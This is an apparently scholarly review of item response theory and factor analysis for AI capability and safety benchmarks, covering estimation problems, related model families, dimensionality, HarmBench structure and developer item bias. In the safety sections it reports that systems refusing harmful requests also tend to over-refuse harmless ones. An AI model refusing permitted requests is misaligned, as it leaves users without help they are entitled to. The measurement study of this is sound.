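An item's estimated difficulty is infinite when every system passes it or every system fails it. Analysts usually delete such items, but the difficulty of an item with only one exception is estimated almost as poorly. Suppose 100 systems all have ability 0 and 99 of them pass. The best-fitting Rasch difficulty is −4.60, but it would be −3.89 if one more system had failed.

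The 2PL adds another problem, because its difficulty is the ratio $-d_j/a_j$. With an intercept $d_j$ of 1, a discrimination $a_j$ of 0.1 gives a difficulty of −10, and 0.05 gives −20. If the estimated discrimination falls to −0.05, the difficulty becomes +20. An item that barely separates the systems can therefore look extremely easy or hard, even though its curve is nearly flat in both cases.

### Do the estimates hold up?

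Simulations can measure estimation errors because the analyst chooses the true parameters and can compare the estimates with them. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) simulated response matrices under three common IRT models, using item parameters and ability distributions from six language-model benchmarks. It compared marginal maximum likelihood, MCMC, variational inference and a neural method across 18,000 conditions.

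The older methods could become infeasible on large benchmarks. The faster ones could handle them, but sometimes gave unreliable item parameters and rankings when there were few systems or their abilities weren't normally distributed. So an evaluator with a long benchmark and few systems may be able to run only the less reliable methods.

Qu and colleagues found that mirt, the standard R package for IRT, failed to converge on four of six benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, even with 2,211 systems. In their simulations, the variational package py-irt was so much less accurate than the alternatives that they left it out of their comparison on real benchmarks.

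These results also weaken the case for the neural method from Zhou and colleagues, which was best at predicting held-out answers, because a method can predict answers well without estimating the parameters accurately. In the four-system example, discriminations of 5 and 20 predict nearly the same answers for those systems, but under the 2PL they give the item very different weights in an ability estimate.

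*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* checked its estimates on real data by randomly dividing its cohort into two halves and fitting the 2PL to each. The 25 items with the highest discriminations in the first half kept, in the second half, an average of only 28% of their fitted discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench, two tests of refusing harmful requests.

Much of this drop comes from how the study chose the items. The highest estimates in a noisy list tend to be high partly by chance, so they fall when somebody measures them again. This matters in practice because an evaluator who builds a short test from the most discriminating items selects them the same way.

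When the study added priors to the model, the items kept 68% and 76%. This is a large improvement, but the two halves can agree on estimates that are inaccurate. A prior strong enough to give every item the same discrimination would produce perfect agreement, and we would learn nothing about the items. The study reports that its priors left most of the parameter distribution unchanged, so this is less of a worry. But splitting the systems at random puts closely related ones in both halves, so the agreement might be lower for systems from a new developer.

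With so few systems, a simpler model can be better even if it is wrong. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, used 172 systems and found that the 2PL and 3PL did no better than the Rasch model, probably because there were too few systems. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, significance tests reject equal discriminations on all eight benchmarks, but the Rasch model scores better on seven of them by the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters more heavily. Discriminations may well differ between items, but the cohort may be too small to show by how much.

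The same study tried a four-parameter model, which adds a ceiling to each item's curve. On several benchmarks it fitted worse than the 3PL. The four-parameter model includes the 3PL as a special case, so its best fit can't be worse, and the software must have failed to find it.

### Related systems

Related systems undermine the assumption that test-takers are independent. A fine-tune, made by training an existing system further, can inherit its base system's knowledge gaps, refusal habits and memorised benchmark answers. If the base system memorised the answer to an item, ten fine-tunes may pass it for the same reason, and the item will look easier than it is.

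The cohort in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* has 192 systems, but 36 come from Alibaba's Qwen family. Some systems listed under other developers, including Nous Research and NVIDIA, have Llama in their names because they build on Meta's Llama systems. Names don't always reveal such relationships. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) found that Miqu-70B, a leaked system from Mistral, was not independent of Llama 2-70B. It also found that 21 systems with the same Llama architecture descended from only six separately trained base systems.

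A standard formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of the cost. If a cohort of $N$ systems consists of families of size $m$, and relatives' answers to the same item have a correlation of $\rho$ after allowing for ability, the cohort is worth about

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent systems when we estimate an item's difficulty. For 100 systems in families of five with a correlation of 0.5, that is 33, and the standard errors are about 1.7 times as large as the usual formula suggests. If relatives always gave the same answers, the cohort would be worth only 20 systems.

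Nobody knows the right value of $\rho$ in general. *PhyloLM* (2024) measures how closely systems are related, by analogy with genetic distance, and uses this to predict their benchmark scores. The predictions explained about 48% of the variance in scores for families that weren't used to fit the predictor. Related systems clearly tend to have similar scores, but this alone doesn't show that their answers still agree once we account for ability, which is what $\rho$ measures.

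Repeated runs of the same system are even more alike than systems from the same family. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) models the number of passes in repeated runs with a binomial distribution, which treats each run as separate evidence. But if a system has memorised an answer, ten passes in ten runs are closer to one observation than to ten. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* estimates the correlation between runs and gives less weight to a system's results on a task when they come from many runs. An analyst could treat families in a similar way by giving each family its own adjustment on each item, or could keep only one system per family. However, the adjustments add parameters, and removing systems shrinks a cohort that was already too small.

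### Clustered abilities and a changing cohort

Abilities also often form clusters, for example when only some systems in a cohort have had safety training. If 50 systems have an ability of −1.5 and another 50 have an ability of 1.5, an item with difficulty 0 and discrimination 3 would split the two groups perfectly about a third of the time, even with 100 systems. Because no system has an ability near 0, the answers provide little information about how steeply the curve rises there.

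Clusters can also bias the estimates if the software assumes normally distributed abilities. Paganin and colleagues use a mixture of normal distributions and estimate the number of distributions from the data. In their simulations, this improved the estimates when abilities weren't normal, with little loss when they were. It also found separate peaks in education and health surveys that the normal model had missed. A hundred related systems provide much less information about the shape of the distribution, so the benefit would probably be smaller.

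Changing the cohort can change the order of the item difficulties, which no rescaling can undo. Suppose that one item is easier for Qwen systems than for Llama systems of the same ability, and another item is easier for Llama systems. The first item may then be estimated as the easier of the two in a cohort of mostly Qwen systems, but as the harder in a cohort of mostly Llama systems. Both orders can be correct for their own cohort, so a published difficulty should come with a list of the systems used to estimate it.

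The range of ability among the tested systems also matters. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) notes that tests correlate when their items vary enough in difficulty to spread out the population. An evaluator who tests only the strongest systems may find hardly any correlation, even between items that clearly separate weak systems from strong ones.

### Priors and hierarchical models

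*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* uses log-normal priors for discriminations and normal priors for intercepts. These keep the estimates finite, but the results can depend on how narrow the priors are.

In the four-system example, suppose we fix the difficulty at 0 and give the logarithm of the discrimination a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. The most plausible discrimination is then about 1.3 instead of infinity (taking the peak on the logarithmic scale). With a standard deviation of 1, it is about 2.2. Both values are reasonable, but they differ only because of the prior, which four answers are too few to outweigh. An analyst with a small cohort should therefore check whether the conclusions hold under a different prior.

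A hierarchical model estimates the prior from the items themselves. It treats the discriminations as draws from a common distribution and estimates that distribution's centre and spread along with the other parameters. If most items have discriminations between 0.5 and 1.5, the model will pull an isolated estimate of 8 strongly towards that range. Having thousands of items does help here, because they give a good estimate of the common distribution.

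The study of text detectors uses this approach, with normal distributions for the abilities, discriminations and intercepts. It also estimates the mean and spread of the abilities, so only the priors determine the origin and unit of its scale. Hierarchical models pull the estimates for unusual items towards those for normal items, which can be a problem when the unusual items are the interesting ones. For example, if an item has a true discrimination of −1 because its answer key is faulty, the model will still pull its estimate towards those of the normal items.

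### Predicting difficulty from the text

The text of a question can also help estimate its difficulty. Truong, Tu and colleagues predict each difficulty from the text instead of fitting it as a separate parameter. They turn each question and its context into a list of numbers, $e_j$, and set $b_j=f_\phi(e_j)$, where $f_\phi$ is a function with adjustable parameters $\phi$. They fit the model with a form of the EM algorithm in which the second half of each round adjusts $\phi$ instead of the individual difficulties. The number of parameters no longer grows with the number of questions, and the model can predict a new question's difficulty before any system has answered it.

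The study used 217,268 questions from 22 datasets covering capabilities and safety, and found that predicted difficulties worked about as well as those estimated from answers, at a much lower cost. Success was measured partly by how well the model separated passes from fails in held-out answers. Much of the model's predictive power came from knowing which questions were hard rather than which systems were able, so a good score on this measure is weaker evidence that the ability estimates are accurate.

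Truong, Tu and colleagues still learned the difficulties from 172 particular systems, so the predictions depend on the cohort in the same way as ordinary estimates. They should also be least reliable where something outside the text makes a question hard or easy, such as a wrong answer key or a leak of the question into training data. The method predicts only difficulty, and the discriminations are often harder to estimate.

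### Newer estimators

Better algorithms can at least remove the computing problem. Qu and colleagues propose a method that replaces the 2PL's loss function with a simpler quadratic function that equals it at the current estimate and is never below it. Minimising the quadratic can't make the fit worse, and is easy to do by updating the discriminations, intercepts and abilities in turn. On the six leaderboard benchmarks, the method was 41 to 86 times as fast as the fastest alternative.

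The algorithm's speed doesn't make up for having so few AI systems. The proof that it converges assumes that the estimates stay within fixed bounds. An item that splits the cohort perfectly breaks this assumption unless the analyst imposes a limit, in which case the estimate would end up at or near that limit. The proof also guarantees only that the algorithm reaches a point where it stops changing the estimates, and that point may not be the best fit overall.

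The neural method from Zhou and colleagues gives one value for each parameter, with no measure of its uncertainty. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) keeps the trained network and approximates the posterior around the parameters of its last layer, which gives intervals for the abilities and difficulties. It had to hold the discriminations fixed to get well-calibrated intervals, so the intervals leave out uncertainty about discrimination, which is often the parameter estimated least precisely from a small cohort.

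Before collecting any answers, an evaluator can also estimate how many systems would be enough. They choose plausible items and abilities, simulate cohorts of different sizes, and find the smallest cohort that gives accurate enough estimates for their purpose. The software package in r-universe's *Monte Carlo Simulation-Based Sample-Size Planning for Item Response Theory* (2026) automates this for the Rasch model, the 2PL and the graded response model, including designs in which some answers are missing. For AI systems, the simulation should include families and clusters, or it will underestimate how many systems are needed.

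## Do capability and safety benchmarks each measure one thing?

A single score is easiest to interpret when one ability accounts for nearly all the systematic differences between systems. Researchers test whether one ability is enough by fitting statistical models with different numbers of abilities, or dimensions, to the same results. Their answers range from one dimension to eight, and much of the disagreement comes from which benchmarks and systems they include and which rule they use to choose the number of dimensions.

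### How to count dimensions

Most studies start with a table of correlations between benchmarks. The eigenvalues of this table divide the total variance in the scores among dimensions. Each benchmark's variance counts as 1, so the eigenvalues for six benchmarks add up to 6. If every pair had a correlation of 0.78, the largest eigenvalue would be 1 + 5 × 0.78 = 4.9 and the other five would be 0.22 each, so one dimension would account for 82% of the variance.

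Unrelated benchmarks also show some correlation by chance, especially in a small cohort. Parallel analysis, which the psychologist John Horn published in 1965, corrects for this. The analyst generates many tables of random numbers the same size as the real table, and keeps a dimension only if its eigenvalue is larger than, say, 95% of the random eigenvalues of the same rank. *AGC-Bench* (2026) applied this method to a creativity test with 83 systems and six domains. The largest eigenvalue was 4.89, far above the random cutoff of 1.53. The other five added up to only 1.11, so there was no second large dimension.

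An older method, Kaiser's rule, keeps every dimension with an eigenvalue above 1. For small cohorts, this keeps far too many dimensions. If 60 systems had completely random scores on 44 tasks, about 18 of the 44 eigenvalues would be above 1.

Parallel analysis can also find too many dimensions when the columns are single items. Suppose 398 items have evenly spread pass rates, and each system passes every item up to some difficulty and fails everything harder. One ability explains these answers perfectly, but the five largest eigenvalues are about 199, 66, 33, 20 and 13. Random answers from 81 systems would give a largest eigenvalue of about 10, so parallel analysis would find at least five dimensions. The extra dimensions appear because items of similar difficulty correlate more strongly with each other than easy items do with hard ones.

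Fit indices measure how well a factor model, which explains the correlations by a few latent variables called factors, reproduces the real correlations. One common index is the root mean square error of approximation:

$$\text{RMSEA}=\sqrt{\frac{\max(\chi^2-df,\,0)}{df\,(N-1)}}$$

Here $\chi^2$ measures the total misfit, $N$ is the number of systems, and $df$ is the number of variances and correlations minus the number of fitted parameters. A lower RMSEA is better. The comparative fit index (CFI) compares the misfit with that of a model in which all the benchmarks are unrelated, and its best value is 1. Under the usual conventions, given in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026), a fit is acceptable if the RMSEA is at most 0.10 and the CFI is at least 0.90, and excellent if the RMSEA is at most 0.06 and the CFI is at least 0.95.

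A more direct test is to hide some of the answers, fit each model to the rest, and see which model best predicts the hidden ones. Studies often report log-loss, the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the answer that occurred. A model that always gives that answer a probability of 80% has a log-loss of 0.22, and one that always gives it 50% has a log-loss of 0.69. Extra dimensions can always improve the fit to the answers the model was fitted to, but they improve predictions of hidden answers only if they capture real patterns in the answers.

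### A general factor in capability scores

Ilić and Gignac's *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024) examines whether language models have a counterpart to the general factor in human intelligence. They took results for 3,862 models from a public leaderboard, removed near-copies, and reported on 591 models and 12 tests. The average correlation between two tests was 0.73, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 between mental tests in people. A general factor accounted for 66% of the variance, compared with 40–50% in people.

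Parallel analysis gave one dimension, but a one-factor model fitted poorly. The structure they had predicted, a general ability with four narrower ones beneath it, produced impossible negative variances. They settled on a general factor, a second factor for knowledge and reading, and extra correlations between three pairs of tests. With $\chi^2=250.42$ and 44 degrees of freedom, the RMSEA is $\sqrt{206.42/(44\times590)}=0.089$, which is acceptable but not excellent. They chose this structure partly by looking at what earlier models had failed to fit, so its fit is weaker evidence than if they had chosen it in advance. The tests were also similar, since nine of the 12 came from MMLU, a single collection of multiple-choice questions.

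Later studies have mostly found a strong general factor too, but they differ on how much else the benchmarks measure. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 systems on 10 widely used benchmarks. Parallel analysis gave one factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance. They also gave ten systems a test of visual pattern reasoning, and scores on it barely correlated with average benchmark performance (0.09). With at most ten systems, the true correlation could easily be 0.6. Even so, a general factor covers only the kinds of task included in the analysis.

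In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) found eight factors in the scores of 60 systems on 44 tasks, and gave them names such as "long-document comprehension" and "social and ethical judgment". They chose the number with Kaiser's rule and a requirement that the factors explain 85% of the variance, and they don't claim that eight is the only correct number. Neither rule compares the eigenvalues with those from random data, so some of the eight factors may be noise.

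Kearns analyzed the accuracies of 4,395 systems on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language and reasoning problems. Parallel analysis gave five factors, and the largest accounted for 72% of the variance that the factors explained. Kearns suspected that this factor mostly reflected the number of weights in a system's neural network, and built a model that included this number and used the log-odds of the accuracies. In that model, the largest factor's share fell to 41%, and the next factor's share was 36%.

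Kearns credits this model with removing the dominant factor, but a version with log-odds and no information about size gave almost the same split, 41% and 37%. The log-odds matter because accuracy can't go above 100%. Among strong systems, scores on easy subtasks level off while scores on hard ones keep rising, and a linear model may need an extra factor to represent the resulting curve. The fall from 72% to 41% doesn't mean that the general factor has gone, because rotating the axes can divide the same shared variance between two correlated factors.

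*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six possible structures using answers from over 4,000 systems to items from six benchmarks. The preferred structure was a bifactor model, which has one general ability and a specific ability for each benchmark. A more flexible version, which lets the specific abilities correlate, had a slightly better RMSEA (0.04 against 0.05) but predicted held-out answers much worse. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen pass above a randomly chosen fail, was 0.77, compared with 0.95 for the bifactor model.

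A model with six unrelated abilities, one per benchmark, also had an AUC of 0.95, although its RMSEA was 0.09. A system's other answers on the same benchmark already predict a hidden answer well, so predicting hidden answers is a weak test of whether the benchmarks share a general ability. The correlations between benchmarks are better evidence. Hardy and colleagues also shuffled the items randomly between benchmarks, and the flexible structures still fitted well. The benchmark labels therefore explain only part of what the general factor leaves unexplained.

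Model size is clearly related to the general factor but doesn't fully explain it. In the study by Hardy and colleagues, general ability rose consistently with the logarithm of size, while most of the benchmark-specific abilities hardly changed. When Kearns removed the part of each score that size predicted, the average correlation between subtasks fell only from 0.64 to 0.48. Larger systems also tend to differ from smaller ones in their training data and methods, and these correlations can't separate the effects of those differences from the effect of size.

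The general factor also accounts for less of the variance in a cohort with a narrower range of ability. Suppose it accounts for 75% of the variance in each benchmark across a cohort that includes both tiny and very large systems. In a cohort where the standard deviation of general ability is half as large and everything else varies as much as before, it would account for 0.1875/(0.1875 + 0.25), or 43%.

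### Three factors across eight safety benchmarks

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* tested up to 192 systems on eight safety benchmarks with a total of 5,255 items, collecting one answer per item at zero temperature. It fitted a separate 2PL model to each benchmark, which gave each system eight ability estimates. It then looked for common factors in those estimates, using the 134 systems that had a valid score on every item.

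One factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted badly, with an RMSEA of 0.32. Two factors explained 69%, with a CFI of 0.88, and three explained 77%, with a CFI of 0.97, but the RMSEA never fell low enough to indicate a close fit. One version of parallel analysis gave three factors and another gave two. The study uses three factors but treats only the need for at least two as robust.

The 77% is a share of the variance in the eight benchmark abilities, not in the individual answers. Three dimensions would cover 38% of that variance (3/8) even if all eight abilities were unrelated.

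| Factor | Benchmarks | Scoring method |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, and OR-Bench-Hard in reverse | Language models as judges |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | Text similarity; a classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Matching set phrases |

HarmBench and SORRY-Bench both give higher scores to systems that refuse harmful requests, and the abilities they measure had a correlation of 0.89. OR-Bench-Hard gives higher scores to systems that answer harmless requests that look harmful, and its correlations with the other two were between −0.67 and −0.77. In this cohort, systems that refused harmful requests more often usually refused harmless ones more often too. Refusal strictness had a correlation of 0.65 with contextual harm and 0.01 with truthfulness.

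The names of the second and third factors are more tentative, since each factor rests on only two benchmarks. The three groups also match the scoring methods, as the table shows. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only two benchmarks scored by matching phrases, so a system that words its refusals in a standard way might do well on both for that reason alone. The study lists AdvBench as a test of refusing harm, not of contextual harm, which makes the factor's name harder to justify. Rescoring all the answers with a single judge would show whether the same three factors still appear.

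The study also fitted multidimensional IRT directly to 5,055 items and tested it on systems left out of the fit. The log-loss per answer works out at about 0.416 with one dimension, 0.394 with two, 0.384 with three and 0.380 with four. The second dimension lowers the loss most, the third lowers it about half as much, and the fourth adds little. The Bayesian information criterion favoured two dimensions. These results agree with the finding that one dimension is too few, but don't settle whether to use two or three.

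### Is HarmBench one test?

*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, an audit from October 2026, used published answers from 81 systems in HELM Safety. Four of the suite's datasets might measure the tendency to refuse harmful requests. Two language models had graded each answer on a five-point scale, and the audit counted an answer as a pass only if both gave it full marks. Nearly every system passed nearly every item on three of the datasets, which left only HarmBench, with 398 usable items and a pass rate of 67%.

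HarmBench has 199 standard items, which make a direct harmful request, and 99 contextual items, which put the request inside a longer scenario. The other 100 are copyright items, which ask for protected text such as song lyrics. The audit compared statistical models that give each AI system one ability for all the items with models that give it a separate ability for each kind of item. It hid a fifth of the answers, fitted the models to the rest, and repeated this with five random splits. In the table below, the training log-loss is calculated from the audit's AIC values, which combine each model's fit with its number of parameters.

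| Model | Abilities | Training log-loss | Held-out log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rasch | 1 | 0.31 | 0.330 |
| 2PL | 1 | 0.47 | 0.470 |
| 3PL | 1 | 0.29 | 0.322 |
| Rasch | 3 (kind of item) | 0.24 | 0.263 |
| 2PL | 3 (kind of item) | 0.23 | 0.258 |
| 2PL | 7 (type of harm) | 0.22 | 0.255 |

Predicting a 67% chance of passing for every answer would give a log-loss of about 0.63. The best model with one ability, the 3PL, reaches 0.322, which is equivalent to giving the actual outcome a probability of 72% each time. Using three abilities raises this to 77% and gives better predictions in all five splits. Using seven, one for each type of harm, is hardly better than using three. The audit also found several eigenvalues above the level for random answers, but this is much weaker evidence for more than one ability because a single ability can produce the same result.

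The result for the 2PL with one ability doesn't show what that model can do. The Rasch model is a special case of the 2PL, so the best 2PL fit must match the training answers at least as well, but the 2PL's training log-loss is much higher than the Rasch model's. Overfitting would instead have produced a good fit to the training answers and poor predictions for the hidden ones. Either the software stopped at a poor solution or its priors kept it away from a better one. The audit used py-irt, the package that Qu and colleagues found inaccurate in their simulations.

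Comparing three abilities with the 2PL's 0.470 would therefore greatly exaggerate their advantage. The audit sensibly makes its main comparison with the 3PL. The improvement from 0.330 to 0.263 within the Rasch family also suggests that the advantage is real, because those models are easier to fit. But the software may have missed a better one-dimensional fit, so the true advantage of three abilities may be smaller than it appears in the table.

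Much of the separation comes from the copyright items. The standard and contextual abilities correlate at 0.785, while copyright correlates with them at 0.451 and 0.603. The audit's explanation is that reproducing a song depends largely on whether the system memorised it. A system that never learned the lyrics can pass without any tendency to refuse.

The audit then removed the copyright items and fitted new 2PL models to the rest. One ability gave a log-loss of 0.293, and separate standard and contextual abilities gave 0.278. Two abilities predicted better in all five splits, but the typical probability for the right answer rose only from about 75% to 76%. There is probably some real difference between the two kinds of item, but it is small enough that a single refusal score for them would still be useful. The audit also says that this result doesn't establish two distinct constructs. (The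 one-ability 2PL worked much better here than on the full set, which is another sign that its first fit had gone wrong.)

### Do developers differ on particular items?

If a benchmark measures one ability, knowing who developed a system shouldn't help predict its answer to an item once we know the system's ability. An item that violates this condition shows differential item functioning (DIF). Groups can differ in average performance without DIF. In the HarmBench data, systems available only through their developers' services passed 78% of items and systems with downloadable weights passed 51%, but the main test found no items with DIF between these groups. The groups' different abilities predicted a gap of about this size.

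The audit's main method, the Mantel–Haenszel test, divides the systems into three bands of similar ability and compares two developers within each band. For one item, let $A_s$ and $B_s$ be the numbers of OpenAI systems in band $s$ that pass and fail, $C_s$ and $D_s$ the same numbers for Anthropic, and $N_s$ their total. The combined odds ratio is

$$\hat\alpha=\frac{\sum_s A_sD_s/N_s}{\sum_s B_sC_s/N_s}.$$

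An odds ratio of 1 means that equally able systems from the two developers have the same odds of passing. Suppose that in one band, 6 of 7 OpenAI systems pass and 2 of 4 Anthropic systems pass. The odds ratio for that band is (6 × 2)/(1 × 2) = 6. If one more Anthropic system had passed, the ratio would have been 2. The audit split only 21 OpenAI and 11 Anthropic systems across three bands, so its estimates for single items are rough.

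To allow for chance, the audit simulated 5,000 response matrices without DIF and recorded the largest item difference in each matrix. It flagged a real item only if its difference exceeded 95% of those maximums. The audit flagged 13 items when it used a single ability for all of HarmBench. Only one flag remained after it matched systems separately on their standard, contextual and copyright abilities. The number of flags from a second method, based on logistic regression, fell from 17 to 2.

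The drop suggests that many of the developer differences applied to whole groups of items. For example, if one developer trains its systems especially hard to refuse copyright requests, those systems will do better on copyright items than their overall ability predicts. Matching systems on copyright ability removes the flags, but only because that estimate already includes the difference between the developers. The audit makes the same point and doesn't conclude that the developers are alike.

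Some smaller differences probably remain. With a less strict cutoff, set separately for each item, we would expect chance alone to flag about 20 of the 398 items. The audit flagged 94 when it used a single ability and 50 when it used separate abilities. Those 50 could reflect real differences between the developers, but systems from one developer are often closely related, which can produce the same excess. The single-ability comparison also needs a good one-dimensional fit, because poor ability estimates would match the wrong systems.

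### Safety benchmarks that track reasoning

*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the research institute Ai2, applied multidimensional IRT to 100 open-weight systems and more than 34,000 items, drawn from six reasoning benchmarks and ten safety benchmarks and analysed together. The analysis used no information about what each benchmark was meant to measure. It found two main dimensions, which Ai2 named general reasoning and safety. Ai2 found the same two dimensions when it repeated the analysis from scratch.

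The table gives the correlations between some benchmark scores and the two abilities. The safety dimension happens to run in the opposite direction to most of the safety scores, so a large negative number in the last column still means a close relationship.

| Benchmark | Intended to measure | General reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Reasoning | 0.97 | −0.21 |
| MATH | Reasoning | 0.70 | −0.41 |
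| HarmBench | Safety | 0.32 | −0.90 |
| WildJailbreak | Safety | 0.14 | −0.90 |
| XSTest | Safety | 0.46 | −0.53 |
| BBQ | Safety | 0.85 | −0.06 |
| WMDP | Safety | −0.89 | 0.21 |

BBQ tests whether systems rely on social stereotypes. In one question, a grandson and his grandfather are trying to book an Uber. The system has to keep track of the two people and answer from the evidence given. A weak system may fail because it gets confused, whether or not it has learned a stereotype about age. Its BBQ score would then improve as its reasoning improved, without any training on bias.

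WMDP tests for knowledge that could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer, and this version gives systems higher scores for not providing it. Stronger reasoners get lower scores because they know more of the answers. A system can therefore look safe on WMDP because it lacks the knowledge. An evaluator assessing dangerous capabilities may want to measure that, but the score is weak evidence of how a knowledgeable system would respond to a harmful request.

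BenchMIRT also found that HarmBench's standard and contextual items tracked safety, while its copyright items were much less related to safety and more related to reasoning. This result, from a different cohort and method, supports the audit's decision to separate the copyright items from the others.

Ai2 reports that BenchMIRT correctly predicted 79% of held-out answers, compared with 70% for a method that assumed a system would do about as well on each item as on the whole benchmark. The simpler method ignores how difficult each item is, so the comparison doesn't show that two dimensions are needed. A Rasch model with one ability per benchmark would have been a fairer test. The plain benchmark average was slightly better than BenchMIRT at ranking systems by their performance on held-out items.

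### Why the counts differ

| Study | Systems | Data in the analysis | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 test scores | One general, one narrower |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 task scores | 8 |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 subtask scores | 5 |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 benchmark scores | 1 |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 domain scores | 1 |
| Hardy and colleagues | Over 4,000 | Items from 6 benchmarks | One general, six specific |
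| *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* | 134 | 8 benchmark abilities | 2 or 3 |
| *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* | 81 | 398 items | More than 1; prefers 3 |
| Ai2 | 100 | Over 34,000 items | 2 |

These counts can all be correct, since each describes a particular set of tests and systems. The choice of benchmarks probably affects the count most. A group of $k$ benchmarks with a correlation of $r$ between each pair produces an eigenvalue of $1+(k-1)r$, if the group is unrelated to everything else. TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer have a correlation of 0.52, so on their own they would produce an eigenvalue of 1.52. Five benchmarks with that same correlation between each pair would produce an eigenvalue of 3.08. An evaluator can turn a minor dimension into a major one by adding more tests of the same kind.

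This may be why BenchMIRT has one safety dimension while the August study has two or three. When a suite mixes reasoning and safety tests, the contrast between those two groups is the largest pattern. Differences between kinds of safety become more prominent when the suite contains only safety tests. Ai2 acknowledges that a different mix of evaluations could reveal different abilities.

These results depend on which systems were tested. Three of the HELM Safety datasets were too easy to separate the audit's 81 systems, but they might separate weaker ones. BenchMIRT covers only systems released by March 2025, and later safety training may have changed how refusal and reasoning are related. A training method that reduces harmful answers without increasing refusals of harmless requests could weaken the negative correlation found in the August study.

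Scoring can also add or remove dimensions. Kearns's largest factor shrank when log-odds replaced accuracies, and the factors in the August study may partly reflect its different judges. The HarmBench audit's strict pass mark puts a mild lapse in the same category as full compliance with a harmful request. If some systems tend to give partial answers, a more lenient pass mark could produce a different structure.

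The results also depend on whether the analysis starts from items or from whole benchmarks. The August study gives each system one HarmBench ability, so its factor analysis can't reveal a division within HarmBench. (Its version had 296 items, close to the 298 that remain after removing the copyright items, so it had probably left those out anyway.) With eight benchmark abilities, an ordinary factor analysis can also estimate at most four factors. Thousands of items can reveal finer divisions, but some of those come from shared wording, near-copies or similar difficulty. Parallel analysis of the items in the August study gave 22 dimensions, which the study treats as an upper bound.

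### When is a single safety score defensible?

Because refusal and over-refusal benchmarks are negatively correlated, a simple average of their scores can be very misleading. Five of the eight benchmarks in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* test refusal of harmful requests, and OR-Bench-Hard tests willingness to answer harmless ones. A system that refused everything would score about 100% on the five and 0% on OR-Bench-Hard. Its average of about 83% would be higher than that of a much more useful system that scored 80% on all six.

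In the study, HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard have an average correlation of −0.18 with each other. Reversing the scores on OR-Bench-Hard raises this to 0.78, because all three then measure how readily a system refuses. This makes the average of the three scores more coherent, but that average also rises when a system refuses more harmless requests, so it is a good measure of strictness but not of safety.

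Averaging scores is easiest to justify when they measure nearly the same thing in the same direction. HarmBench's standard and contextual items come close to this, so averaging them loses little information. A summary of *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* suggests checking whether a new benchmark measures something the suite doesn't already cover and whether its scores point the same way as the others. Without the first check, a suite with three similar refusal benchmarks and one truthfulness benchmark can unintentionally give refusal three times the weight of truthfulness.

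A composite can also be defensible when its parts measure different things, if someone chooses the weights for a stated purpose. Suppose one system refuses 95% of harmful requests and answers 80% of harmless ones, while another refuses 80% and answers 95%. Both average 87.5%. If 1% of the requests a service receives are harmful, the second system causes less total damage unless answering a harmful request is more than 99 times as bad as refusing a harmless one. Developers of a homework helper and of a tool for virologists could reasonably choose different weights and so rank the two systems differently.

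This kind of score adds up harms, which don't all have to reflect a single ability. But it assumes that good performance in one area can make up for bad performance in another. Where that is unacceptable, as it might be for help with biological weapons, requiring a minimum safety score for each kind of harm makes more sense than taking an average.

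## What links between items remain once ability is taken out?

Even when one ability accounts for most of the differences between systems, some pairs of items stay correlated among systems of equal ability. Psychometricians call this local dependence, and it violates the assumption of local independence. On AI benchmarks, the cause is often mundane, such as a shared passage, template, answer format or source of training data.

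### Finding the leftover links

The usual method starts with residuals, the differences between a system's scored answers and the probabilities the fitted model predicts. A system with a predicted 80% chance of passing an item has a residual of 0.2 if it passes and −0.8 if it fails. Yen's Q3 statistic is the correlation between two items' residuals across systems. A clearly positive value means that systems that do better than expected on one item also tend to do so on the other.

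Q3 averages below zero even when items are independent. In the Rasch model, the maximum-likelihood ability makes each system's residuals add up to zero, so if one residual is positive, the others must average below zero. With $M$ similar items, the average Q3 is about $-1/(M-1)$, which is −0.05 for 21 items but −0.5 for three. *Measuring Perceived Social Support After Disaster*, a study of a questionnaire for people, flagged 40 pairs of questions whose Q3 was above 0.20 or below −0.20 and attributed this to similar content. Two of those pairs come from a block of only three questions, where independent questions could easily have a Q3 below −0.20, so these two flags may not be evidence of a link.

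*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) treats each criterion in a rubric for grading AI answers as an item. For each pair of criteria, it estimates ability from the other criteria only. This removes the negative bias but introduces a positive one, since an answer whose ability is underestimated will tend to score higher than predicted on both criteria. The study therefore simulates data that satisfy local independence exactly, runs them through the same calculations, and compares the real correlations with the simulated ones instead of with a fixed cutoff.

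Hardy and colleagues describe another test, the modification index, which estimates how much the fit would improve if the model allowed an extra correlation between two items. An analyst can calculate it for every pair without refitting the model. But a benchmark with 398 items has 79,003 pairs, and at the usual 5% level the test would flag nearly 4,000 of them by chance alone.

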